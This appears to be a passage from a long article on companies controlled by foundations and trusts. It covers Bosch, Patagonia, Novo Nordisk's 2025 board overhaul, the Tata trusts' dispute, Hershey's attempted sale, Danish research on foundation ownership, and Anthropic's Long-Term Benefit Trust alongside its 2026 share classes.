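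The founder's descendants hold the remaining votes, about 7%. According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020), they decided to transfer almost all of their 7.4% stake to non-profit bodies. They kept 0.001% of the capital, which carries their votes.

Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* justifies the split with a 1972 remark by Hans Merkle, who then ran the company. Merkle thought the split let the charity work for the common good without calling Bosch's business practices into question. A charity that pays for medical research does not have to defend the closure of a car-parts factory. The partners can support years of reinvestment without worrying about who will fund next year's grants.

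The partners choose their own successors. They have included outsiders and former Bosch executives, and former chief executives have often led the partnership. Some partners also sit on Bosch's supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The partners therefore know the business well, but some have to judge strategies they helped to design. They can't fill the whole supervisory board, because German law lets employees elect half of it at a company this large.

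Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, adopted a similar split in September 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family transferred all their shares to two new bodies (Patagonia, *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose”*). The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, which is 2% of the total. The Holdfast Collective, which funds environmental causes, received the other 98%, which has no votes. Fortune (2022) valued that 98% at about $3 billion.

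The Chouinard family elects the leaders of the Patagonia Purpose Trust, and family members and close advisers oversee it. Appointments to Patagonia's board and changes to the company's charter need the trust's approval. The Chouinards have therefore given up their wealth in the company but kept much of their control over it. This may be the best way to protect the founder's intentions while the people who knew him are in charge, but it is less clear how well it will work when their grandchildren choose the trustees.

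In both companies, the body that receives most of the profits cannot vote. If Patagonia's trust supported a switch to much more expensive cotton that halved the company's profits, the Holdfast Collective would have half as much to spend on protecting forests and could not vote against the change. Holdfast can also support political candidates, according to The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy*, so the cut would reduce its political influence too.

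The five controlling bodies have very different stakes:

| Company | Controlling body | Share of capital | Share of votes | Who chooses the body's members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | 0.01% | About 93% | The existing partners |
| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2% | 100% | The Chouinard family |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 28% | About 77% | Mainly the foundation's own board; employees elect some |
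| Tata Sons | Tata Trusts, a group of charities | About 66% | About 66%, plus special votes for the directors they nominate | The existing trustees |
| Hershey, in 2002 | Hershey Trust Company | About 31% | About 77% | Its own board |

Neither Bosch's partnership nor Patagonia's trust has had a major public dispute with the managers it supervises. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has.

### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

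Novo Nordisk is the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls it through an investment company, Novo Holdings, which holds special shares that each carry ten times as many votes as a share the public can buy.

By the spring of 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak, and its American rival Eli Lilly was overtaking it in weight-loss drugs. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Its board made the decision after discussions with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which had no direct power to dismiss him. Mike Doustdar, who ran the company's international business, took over in August.

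The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, also joined the company's board as an observer. Fortune (2025) reported that he was expected to become a full director the following year.

In autumn 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk's board agreed that the board had to change but disagreed about how many directors to replace. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep most of its members, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to the board's statement in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman to Step Down in Board Rift Over Pace of Change* (2025) described the dispute as one about speed.

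On 21 October the board said that, after considering the foundation's majority of the votes, it had decided to call a shareholder meeting. Chair Helge Lund, the vice-chair and five independent directors would leave. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025) listed the five directors who would stay. Four represented employees and the fifth was Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, so no independent director elected by shareholders would remain.

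The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) named its candidates the same day, with Sørensen for chair. One of them, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew before the meeting. The foundation did not propose a substitute and left the new board to find two more candidates for the annual meeting in March (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

Shareholders met on 14 November and elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice-chair and two other new directors, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). The board had shrunk from twelve members to nine. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reported that Norway's state investment fund abstained and that CalSTRS, a pension fund for Californian teachers, voted against the candidates. The foundation would have won even if every other shareholder had opposed it.

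The seven directors stepped aside before the vote because the foundation had convinced them that it was serious about replacing them. An ordinary investor would have had to persuade other shareholders, probably in a campaign lasting months.

In February 2026 Novo Nordisk nominated two experienced drug executives, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira, to its board. insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας* treated the nominations as a test of Sørensen's promise to bring in more knowledge of the industry, and noted that the shares had fallen by 49% in a year. That fall is weak evidence against the new board, which had been in office for about three months, too short a time to develop a drug or win back American patients.

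Norway's fund planned to abstain again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March, citing concerns about the protection of shareholders. He was due to serve for two or three years and help the managers restructure the company (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*).

### Did the foundation start to run the company?

The foundation did not formally take over the running of Novo Nordisk. Doustdar and his managers run the company, and the chair of a Danish company supervises its management. Sørensen also gave up one of his other posts, as chair of Novo Holdings, which announced that Lars Green would replace him. It also said that the foundation wanted Sørensen to chair Novo Nordisk only for a limited period.

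In practice the foundation came close to running the company. Sørensen had been in charge of the company for 16 years, and his task now included helping its current managers through a restructuring. A chief executive would find it hard to treat his advice as optional, especially when he also led the foundation that had just removed most of the board.

Sørensen chairs both Novo Nordisk's board and the board of the foundation that controls the company. If the company's board performs badly, the foundation's board has to decide whether to replace it. His colleagues at the foundation can vote against him, but they will have to judge their own chair. The Guardian's editor has a similar advantage because she sits on the Scott Trust's board, though she does not chair it.

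Hansmann and Thomsen found the highest profits at Danish companies where the foundation's board and the company's board overlapped slightly. One or two shared directors would look moderate by their measure, but a simple count does not distinguish an ordinary member from a former chief executive who chairs both boards.

The foundation had a reasonable case for acting this way. It had concluded that the old board was too slow, and an outsider would have needed months to learn the business, while Sørensen could start at once. But the foundation could have moved just as quickly, with less risk, if another member of its board had taken charge of its decisions about Novo Nordisk while Sørensen chaired the company.

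Denmark's foundations also share a small pool of people. Green, the new chair of Novo Holdings, sits on the boards of LEO Pharma and H. Lundbeck, two other drug companies that foundations control. In November 2026 the Lundbeck Foundation chose Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, as its next chief executive, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). These people understand both drug companies and foundations, but they may find it awkward to remove someone they expect to work with again.

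### The Tata trusts and their special votes

Tata Sons is the holding company of India's Tata group, which makes steel and cars and owns Air India. Charitable trusts set up by members of the Tata family own about 66% of Tata Sons. The Shapoorji Pallonji Group, a family business, owns 18.37%, and Tata companies own 12.87%, according to National Herald's *Tata Sons board backs listing, rejects Noel Tata's restructuring plan*.

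The trusts also have unusually strong rights on the board. Under Article 104B of the company's internal rules, the two largest trusts, named after Sir Dorabji Tata and Sir Ratan Tata, can together nominate a third of the directors. Under Article 121, any decision that the board takes by majority vote also needs the support of a majority of the trusts' nominees at the meeting, so the nominees can block a proposal that every other director supports.

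Cyrus Mistry, whose family controls the Shapoorji Pallonji Group, became chairman of Tata Sons in 2012. The trusts' influence was central to a dispute in which they lost confidence in him and he complained that the trustees were interfering in the business. The board removed him as chairman on 24 October 2016, and shareholders removed him as a director the following February.

Mistry's removal took one board meeting, but the lawsuits over it lasted more than four years. His family companies argued that the trusts had abused their rights, and in 2019 an appeal tribunal ordered his reinstatement. India's Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2021. Outlook Business' *The Tata Power Struggle* explains that the court upheld the company's rules, including the rights of the directors whom the trusts nominate. The ruling confirmed the trustees' strong powers but did not settle what would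 happen if the trustees disagreed.

### When the trustees disagreed

Ratan Tata, who had led both the company and the trusts, died in October 2024. His half-brother Noel Tata became chairman of the trusts, and the trustees soon split into factions.

On 11 September 2025 the trustees of the Tata trusts voted four to two, with Noel Tata in the minority, against renewing the term of Vijay Singh, one of their nominees on the Tata Sons board. Singh resigned, which left the trusts with only two nominees, Noel Tata and Venu Srinivasan. In October the trustees split three to three over whether to keep Mehli Mistry, a close associate of Ratan Tata, as a trustee, according to people who spoke to ThePrint, and the tie ended his term.

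About a week later, the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust appointed two new trustees, including Noel Tata's 32-year-old son, Neville. Outlook Business' *Noel Tata Strengthens Grip on Tata Trusts* reported that the trust also cut Srinivasan's life term to three years to comply with a new state rule. Jimmy Tata, Ratan Tata's younger brother and himself a trustee, later complained that the chairman's family was gaining control of the charities. People Matters' *Jimmy Tata accuses Noel of seeking "back-door takeover" of Tata Sons* reported, citing people familiar with the conversation, that he argued the trusts' childless founders had meant them to serve the public.

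By 2026 the main disagreements were about the company's chairman and a stock market listing. N. Chandrasekaran had led Tata Sons since 2017. In July 2025 the trustees unanimously recommended a third term for him, but the decision was put off. On 12 August 2026 he told the board that he would leave when his term ended in February 2027, and the trusts accepted this the next day.

India's central bank had classed Tata Sons as a large financial institution and was therefore requiring it to list its shares. Noel Tata feared that new shareholders would demand quick profits. Srinivasan and Singh replied that the trusts would keep their shares and dividends. They cited Novo Nordisk and Hershey as listed companies in which a foundation or trust has kept its influence (their letter appears in Mathew, *Tata power tussle*).

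On 17 September Chandrasekaran told the board that he had changed his mind. He abstained from the vote on his own reappointment. Srinivasan and three other directors voted for him and Noel Tata voted against, so the trusts' two nominees were split. Harish Manwani, an independent director who was chairing that part of the meeting, used a casting vote to declare the resolution passed, according to *What Tata Trusts’ suits in Bombay High Court say* (Joshi, 2026).

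The trusts argue that Article 121 was not satisfied because "a majority of two is two and not one". They say a casting vote can break a tie in the whole board but not a tie between their nominees. Mint's *Tata Group's November test* reported that Tata Sons maintains the special procedure did not apply to a reappointment, and that it has obtained supporting opinions from two former Supreme Court judges.

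The company's lawyer, Harish Salve, also asked why Noel Tata's vote should count for more than Srinivasan's. Noel Tata's lawyer asked why the company complained of being held to ransom only when his client was the one voting no. Hindustan Times' *Bombay HC refuses to stall Tata Sons board meet* reports both arguments.

The trusts are right that one vote out of two is not a majority. But their reading gives each nominee a veto, although the rule was designed to protect the trusts' collective view. The trustees had helped to create the tie. If Singh had still been on the board, there would have been three nominees, and the reappointment would probably have passed by two votes to one, because he supported it.

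Attendance also matters, because the rule counts only the nominees at the meeting. If Srinivasan had been absent, Noel Tata's single vote would have been a majority. Srinivasan later complained to the state's charity commissioner that the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust had issued a resolution on 16 September to stop him from taking part or voting, according to The New Indian Express's *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (2026).

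Srinivasan and Singh argue that a nominee, as a director of Tata Sons, owes duties to the company and so should not simply vote as the trusts wish. The directors chosen by the map publisher's trustees were in the same position. But the special vote at Tata makes sense only if the nominees speak for the trusts in some way. If each uses his own judgement about the company, the vote protects the two nominees' own views.

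### A majority owner that could not vote

On 26 November two of the trusts sued the company they partly own, asking the Bombay High Court to declare the reappointment void. The next day the judge refused to stop a board meeting planned for 30 November, but made any decisions taken there subject to the outcome of the case. Hindustan Times' *Bombay High Court allows Tata Sons meet* reported that the next hearing would be on 21 January 2027, four months after the disputed vote.

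On 30 November the Tata Sons board approved a plan to list the company, with five of the six directors in favour. The trusts' nominees split again, and this time Chandrasekaran used the casting vote himself, as Hindustan Times' *Tata Sons gets board approval for listing* reported. By early December the company was preparing to list in the second half of 2027, according to Amar Ujala's *टाटा संस ने तेज की आईपीओ की तैयारी* (2026).

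The Tata trusts own 66% of Tata Sons, but they could not easily call a shareholder meeting and replace the directors who had defied them, as majority owners normally would. The Sir Ratan Tata Trust argues that a 15 May order from the charity commissioner bars its trustees from meeting until an inquiry is complete, according to Business Today's *Tata Trusts row*. In August, trustees asked the commissioner to let that trust take part in important meetings before Tata Sons' annual meeting, Business Standard's *Tata Trusts to Charity Commissioner* (2026) reported.

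Tata Sons would struggle to assemble a quorum for a shareholder meeting without the Sir Ratan Tata Trust, according to Press Trust of India sources in ETV Bharat's *Tata Sons Board Sets IPO Plan In Motion* (2026). The company planned to seek approval at such a meeting for both Chandrasekaran's new term and the listing, so the freeze held up its plans too. But its board could keep working in the meantime, and the trustees had no quick way to replace it.

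The regulator's order may be justified, since someone has to investigate complaints about a charity. But it also prevented the trusts from using a large block of votes during the most important dispute in their recent history. The founders of a controlling trust need to decide in advance who votes its shares while a regulator investigates the trustees.

### Hershey's attempted sale

A public official intervened at Hershey, the American chocolate company, because the trustees wanted to give up control. The company's founder, Milton Hershey, had no children. In 1909 he and his wife created a trust for a school for orphaned boys, and he later gave the trust his controlling stake in the company. The school now educates about 2,000 children from low-income families. The trustee is the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors choose their own successors.

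By 2002 more than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey shares. A collapse in their price could have hurt the school badly, and trustees generally have a duty to spread their investments. In July the public learned that the trustees had asked the company to look for a buyer. The share price rose by about a quarter, from $62.50 to $78.30.

Many people in the town of Hershey were horrified because the company was a major local employer and a buyer might close its factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop the sale. He was running for governor, which gave him a political reason to side with the town.

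In early September the court granted a temporary injunction. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion, but on 17 September, less than two months after the plan became public, the trustees voted by ten to seven to abandon the sale. Most of the trustees left the board within months, under pressure from the attorney general. Pennsylvania also passed a law that requires trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before they give up control of a company, so that he can ask a court to review the decision.

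Whether Fisher protected the trust is debatable. Its purpose was to educate children, and selling the shares at a high price would have given the school more money and a safer mix of investments. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's.

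The town's supporters could answer, probably correctly, that Milton Hershey built the company, the school and the community together and would have hated to see them separated. But a founder who wants his trustees to protect a town should write that into the trust's purpose. Otherwise the trustees have to guess how much of the school's money he would have spent on the town.

The new trustees kept control of the company, but their conduct soon caused concern. In 2006 the trust paid about $12 million for a local golf course, far more than its appraised value. The attorney general's office investigated the purchase and the directors' generous fees. In 2013 the trust agreed to new rules on pay, conflicts of interest and land purchases.

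In early 2016 the office accused the trust of breaking that agreement and pressed for several directors to leave. Under a settlement reached in July, several long-serving directors agreed to go, and directors were limited to ten years on the board and had their pay restricted. Directors who stay for decades can fill a self-perpetuating board with allies, so a term limit addresses one cause of the trouble, although the board still chooses its own new members.

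Meanwhile, the food company Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey. Hershey's board rejected the offer at the end of June, and Mondelez gave up in August. Any buyer would have needed the support of the trust, whose leadership was about to change, and might then have faced a challenge from the attorney general under the 2002 law.

In August 2016 a jury convicted the attorney general, Kathleen Kane, of perjury in an unrelated case, and she resigned. Her office had still completed the settlement, because the power to supervise the trust belonged to the office rather than to her personally.

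## What studies of foundation-owned companies have found

Disputes like those at Tata and Hershey are a poor guide to what usually happens when a trust or foundation controls a company, because uneventful cases rarely make the news. Researchers have therefore compared hundreds of foundation-owned companies with ordinary ones. Most of this work is Danish, since foundations control about a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and a public register lists them. On average, foundation-owned companies earn about as much as others, borrow less and last longer, but it is much harder to tell whether foundation ownership is the cause.

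### Profits

Economists had good reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Outsiders can rarely remove a foundation's directors, and the directors gain nothing personally from higher profits. Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation directors received about $13,600 a year on average, a third of what directors received at listed companies with other owners. Their average age was 64, so few were likely to be working towards a better job.

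Yet foundation-owned companies seem to earn normal profits. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) found that among Denmark's 300 largest companies, the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest from 1982 to 1992. Their return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) averaged 11.4%, against 11.3% for family companies and 10.9% for companies with many small investors. From 1995 to 2002 the figures were 14.5%, 12.4% and 9.1%. From 2003 to 2008 foundation-owned companies earned 11.1%, against 12.7% for all listed Danish companies. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

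Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found no difference in stock returns between foundation-owned and other companies after allowing for risk, according to a later summary by Thomsen. They also found no difference in Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets.

For Germany, Hansmann and Thomsen cite a 2002 study by Herrmann and Franke as showing that foundation-owned companies performed about as well as companies with other owners, though other researchers read it as showing that they did better. German samples are hard to interpret because some foundations exist to support a family and others to support a charity. Hosseini-Görge (2018), in *Foundation-owned firms in Germany*, adds that the goals of a foundation and its company often diverge. A charitable foundation may want steady income for its grants in a year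 when the company needs the money for a new factory.

Hansmann and Thomsen give three reasons to be careful with the Danish averages. First, foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish firms, which are then delisted and drop out of the comparison. Second, foundations usually refuse to sell, so their most profitable companies stay in it. Third, small foundation-owned companies tend to earn less than their rivals, while large ones tend to earn more.

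The third reason is that a foundation-owned company may look profitable because it is short of money. Suppose the map publisher's capital costs 8% a year, and it could invest $1 million in each of three projects, returning 20%, 15% and 10% a year. A company that could raise all the money would do all three and earn $450,000 a year, an average return of 15%. A company whose foundation refused to bring in new shareholders might afford only the best two. Its average return would be higher, at 17.5%, but it would earn only $350,000 a year.

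The best-known evidence against foundation control is Klick and Sitkoff's estimate of what blocking the Hershey sale cost shareholders. Hansmann and Thomsen object that the estimate covers only one event at one company. They also point out that Hershey's shares did much better than its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the event. But that performance does not refute the estimate, since Hershey could have done well and still have been worth more to a buyer.

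### Debt, managers and survival

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) examined more than profits. It followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers also made separate comparisons with large companies and with family companies. Their estimates allow for size, profits and industry.

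| Foundation-owned companies had | Compared with all others | Compared with large companies | Compared with family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less variation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 points | 2.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Lower odds of closing or merging into another company in a given year | 36% | 58% | No clear difference |
| Fewer senior managers leaving per year | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
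| More equity as a share of assets, and so less debt | 11 points | 8 points | 6 points |

Apart from the first row, these figures apply to companies that had not made a loss the year before. After a loss, foundation-owned companies lost their managers about as often as companies in general, and more often than family companies, where the researchers suggest that owner-managers find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives. Foundations therefore seem to be patient with managers in good years but not to protect them after a loss, although the data do not show who was dismissed and who chose to leave.

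Thomsen and colleagues also gave each company a score from 0 to 1 on nine signs of long-term thinking. Foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and others 0.46. The difference came mainly from finances, such as how long the companies had to repay their debts. On investment, foundation-owned companies scored slightly higher than companies in general but lower than other large companies.

Once the researchers allowed for other differences, foundation-owned companies did no better than others on the employee part of the score, which covers wages, changes in staff numbers and job cuts. This is surprising because the researchers had cited a 2017 paper on reputation and labour, by Børsting and Thomsen, for the view that foundation-owned companies are more stable employers. Earlier work by Thomsen had also found that these companies have better reputations, which may still be deserved.

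Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. But founders typically set up a foundation when the company is already about 30 years old, which distorts the comparison.

Foundation-owned companies can appear to last longer than others because their founders gave them away after they had already survived for decades. Suppose 100 people start map publishers in the same year, 40 of the companies are still in business after 30 years, and ten of those 40 founders then give theirs to foundations. All ten foundation-owned companies have survived for 30 years, compared with 30 of the other 90, but the foundations didn't cause the difference because they didn't exist yet. Any sample of old companies has the same problem, since it leaves out the companies that failed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance*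 (2024) describes a study of credit risk whose foundation-controlled companies include Husqvarna, which was founded in 1689. Few of its competitors from that year still exist, so the study couldn't include the rest.

Thomsen and colleagues partly correct for this by counting only from age 30. Of the ordinary companies alive at that age, 80% were gone by 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This is the best figure in favour of foundations, but it doesn't show that they keep companies alive, because a founder who wants a lasting legacy is unlikely to give a foundation a company that is about to fail. The researchers accept that founders may choose foundations for companies that already plan for the long term.

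A company also counts as gone if it merges into another. A foundation that refuses every offer for its company therefore improves its survival record, whether or not a sale would have been better for customers or staff.

### How Hansmann and Thomsen scored distance

Hansmann and Thomsen avoided some of these problems by comparing foundation-owned companies only with one another. They asked whether a company earns more when its foundation is more distant from its managers. They chose 110 of the larger Danish companies in which a foundation held more than half the votes, and gave each company one point for each of six features. In their 2013 paper they called the total a measure of managerial distance. By 2018 they had slightly changed the scoring and renamed the measure the Foundation Governance Index.

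The table shows average return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns.

| A company scores a point if | Return without the point | Return with the point |
|---|---|---|
| No more than two people sit on both boards | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside investors own some of the capital, but the shares are not listed | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Its shares trade on the stock exchange | 4.2% | 10.6% |
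| The foundation owns more than one company | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| The foundation has a different address | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| The foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The highest possible score is five, because a company can't earn both the second and the third point. Companies that scored one had an average return of 2.9%, those that scored three had 6.1%, and those that scored five had 12.6%. About one in twenty companies scored five.

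Larger companies tend to score higher and also to earn more, so Hansmann and Thomsen used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After allowing for size, age, industry and year, they found that each extra point went with a return 1.1 percentage points higher, a big difference given that the average return was 5%. If the map publisher had assets of $10 million, one point would be worth $110,000 a year.

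That figure is hard to believe as a direct effect. The foundation could gain a point by moving its office across the street, and that move alone is unlikely to earn the company $110,000. Hansmann and Thomsen treat the features as signs of a broader difference in how a foundation sees its role. When they included the six features as separate variables in one regression, only private outside ownership stood out, and only weakly.

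The score also gives its highest rating to boards with no members in common, although such companies earned only 3.5%, against 9.4% for those with a slight overlap. The 3.5% figure comes from only about eight companies, so it is weak evidence that foundations can be too distant. The score also counts a shared chair like any other shared member, so it could miss a loss of distance like the one at Novo Nordisk in 2025.

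### Does distance cause higher profits?

Profits may create distance between a foundation and its company, because a profitable company can more easily list its shares, pay for outside directors and rent its foundation a separate office. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 distance scores for 84 companies. Each additional point was associated with a return about 1.3 percentage points higher in 2003–2008, while high profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores later. This makes it less likely that profits created the distance, though the researchers admit that 1998 may have been an unusual year. The results also don't rule out that a capable founder both built a strong company and designed a good foundation for it.

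To exclude such lasting differences, Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself in other years. The effect almost disappeared, falling to 0.06 points. But scores hardly changed over the five years, so the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a loss of nearly two points to a gain of about two.

Hansmann and Thomsen instead treat the choice of structure as a matter of chance. The foundation directors they spoke to had no agreed view on the right distance between foundation and company, and most structures seemed to be left over from family circumstances or the founder's friendships. In 39% of cases the two boards overlapped completely. If founders chose without thinking about profits, comparing their companies comes closer to an experiment. This is plausible for the number of shared directors but less so for a stock market listing, which owners usually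 choose deliberately.

The evidence on chief executives suggests how distance between a foundation and its company might raise profits. About 6.5% of the companies changed their chief executive each year, and each extra point of distance was associated with about 60% higher odds of a change. The link seemed strongest when profits were low. A company whose foundation replaces a struggling chief executive sooner could well earn more.

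Managers find a distant board harder to win over, which may help it act sooner. Hansmann and Thomsen add that the board's directors may come to identify with the foundation and its founder, and see the company as their responsibility rather than as a group they belong to.

That sense of responsibility may also explain why companies with a member of the founder's family on the foundation's board earned about 2.5 percentage points more. A relative may remind the other directors that the company was once the founder's.

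Danish savings banks provide a rough test of what happens when a foundation's board is not separate from the company's. Under a 1988 law, savings associations could become companies controlled by foundations, but most of each foundation's board also had to sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor supervision by the foundations' directors. In 2011 parliament dropped the requirement that the boards overlap. The banks are an imperfect comparison with other foundation-owned companies because they had no admired founder and were often mediocre before they converted.

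One finding goes against the theory. A foundation with its own chief executive ought to be more distant from its company, and Hansmann and Thomsen first included this as a seventh feature. They removed it from the 2013 score because it didn't help to predict profits. In the 2018 version, companies whose foundations had a chief executive earned 2.8 percentage points less than the others. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a full-time chief executive may grow too attached to the company. That may be right, but their measure is less convincing because they left out a feature that didn't fit.

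### Denmark and its foundations

Danish results may not apply elsewhere. Until 1987 a founder could give shares to a foundation without paying inheritance, wealth or capital gains tax, so some founders may have cared more about avoiding tax than about the foundation's purpose. Danish foundations must also send the regulator audited accounts that disclose deals involving a conflict of interest, so a purchase like the Hershey trust's overpriced golf course would be harder to hide.

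*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, and concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable. It adds that success needs a climate of good governance, which other countries may lack. American evidence is scarce because a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's votes.

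Much of the research also has financial ties to its subject. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project behind their study of long-term owners. Steen Thomsen's professorship is named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation (Sanders and Thomsen, *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective*). Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a 2020 grant to him of about 1.05 million kroner for further work. He and his colleagues have also published unfavourable findings about foundation ownership, such as the bank failures and the weak profits of smaller companies. But the field depends heavily on this one group and would benefit from more researchers without such funding.

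### Measuring loyalty to a purpose

Profit and survival are reasonable tests for a foundation whose charter requires it to keep a brewery healthy, but not for a body like the Scott Trust, whose newspaper runs at a loss. A newer study, described by one of its authors in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, comes closer to measuring whether companies serve their purpose. It compared companies in 28 countries and found that foundation-owned ones scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings, which investors use to judge a company's conduct. But these ratings apply general standards, not the purpose set by each foundation. The map publisher could score well for its low emissions and independent directors in a year when it tripled the price of school maps.

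### Votes without profits

Every foundation in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample held some of the company's capital along with its votes. Only about 4% of the observations came from foundations with a quarter of the capital or less, so the study provides almost no direct evidence about bodies like Bosch's partnership or Anthropic's trust. The companies in that small group earned 4.6%, slightly below average. Returns were highest, at 9.9%, where the foundation held between half and three-quarters of the capital.

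Some of the findings depend on the foundation's money. Thomsen and colleagues attribute low debt partly to the foundation's legal duty to preserve its wealth, most of which is in the company. A trust with no capital at stake has no such duty. Foundations can also be patient because nobody can demand dividends from them, while investors who hold all the rights to profit may press the company to pay out. The argument for a charitable purpose depends on the foundation giving the dividends away, so that its directors want the company to earn more.

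The findings about people are more likely to apply to a trust that receives no dividends. Its trustees can still become too close to managers, or be slow to replace those who perform badly. A slight overlap between the boards could keep the trustees informed, and a separate office and staff could help them form their own view. Stable control does not depend on dividends either, as long as the trust's terms stop the trustees from selling or surrendering their votes.

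But if distance worked in Denmark, it did so by making directors focus more on profits. Hansmann and Thomsen gave a point for a stock market listing because a foundation's board can't ignore investors' judgement of the company when it is visible in the share price. A share price doesn't measure how well a company serves its purpose, so the map publisher's trustees would need their own figures, such as the number of errors per map and what schools pay, from someone other than the managers they are judging.

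## What Anthropic's trustees can and cannot do

Anthropic's trustees, like the map publisher's, learn about the company mainly from the people they are supposed to supervise. They can elect and remove a majority of its directors, but they cannot dismiss its chief executive or block the release of an AI model. On one reading of the October 2026 filing, the company's founders and employees can overrule the trustees by acting together.

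### The 2023 design

Anthropic created Class T shares in 2023 so that the trust could elect directors, and it planned to increase the trustees' power in stages. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees would at first choose one of the company's five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising targets. The delay gave Anthropic and its investors time to find faults in an untested arrangement, but it also let the other directors outvote the trust's choices in the early years. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust on an online forum, gives September 2027 as the promised date for a majority. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of the board.

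Anthropic planned for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The short terms let the trustees quickly replace a colleague who has stopped paying attention, but they could just as quickly replace one who keeps raising unwelcome objections.

The charter also entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain important actions by the board, but they could not block those actions. They could only try to change a decision through the directors they had chosen. The Scott Trust, by contrast, must consent before anyone sells The Guardian.

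### What changed with the share offering

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The American securities regulator declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and the sale closed two days later. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic promised to issue the founders' special share immediately before the sale closed and to authorise the employees' special class at closing. The new terms should therefore have applied since 20 November.

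Anthropic now has five classes of common share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
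| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The initial members of Founder LLC are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct 50.1% of the general vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote.

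New Class A shares do not dilute the founders' share, because its weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%. The seven founders together also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, according to figures in Financial Express. They can therefore fill every board seat that does not belong to the trust, even if public investors object, but they have no vote on the trust's seats.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic justifies this arrangement by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be better stewards than investors who want quick profits. But two of them run the company day to day, so the arrangement also strengthens the managers the board is meant to supervise.

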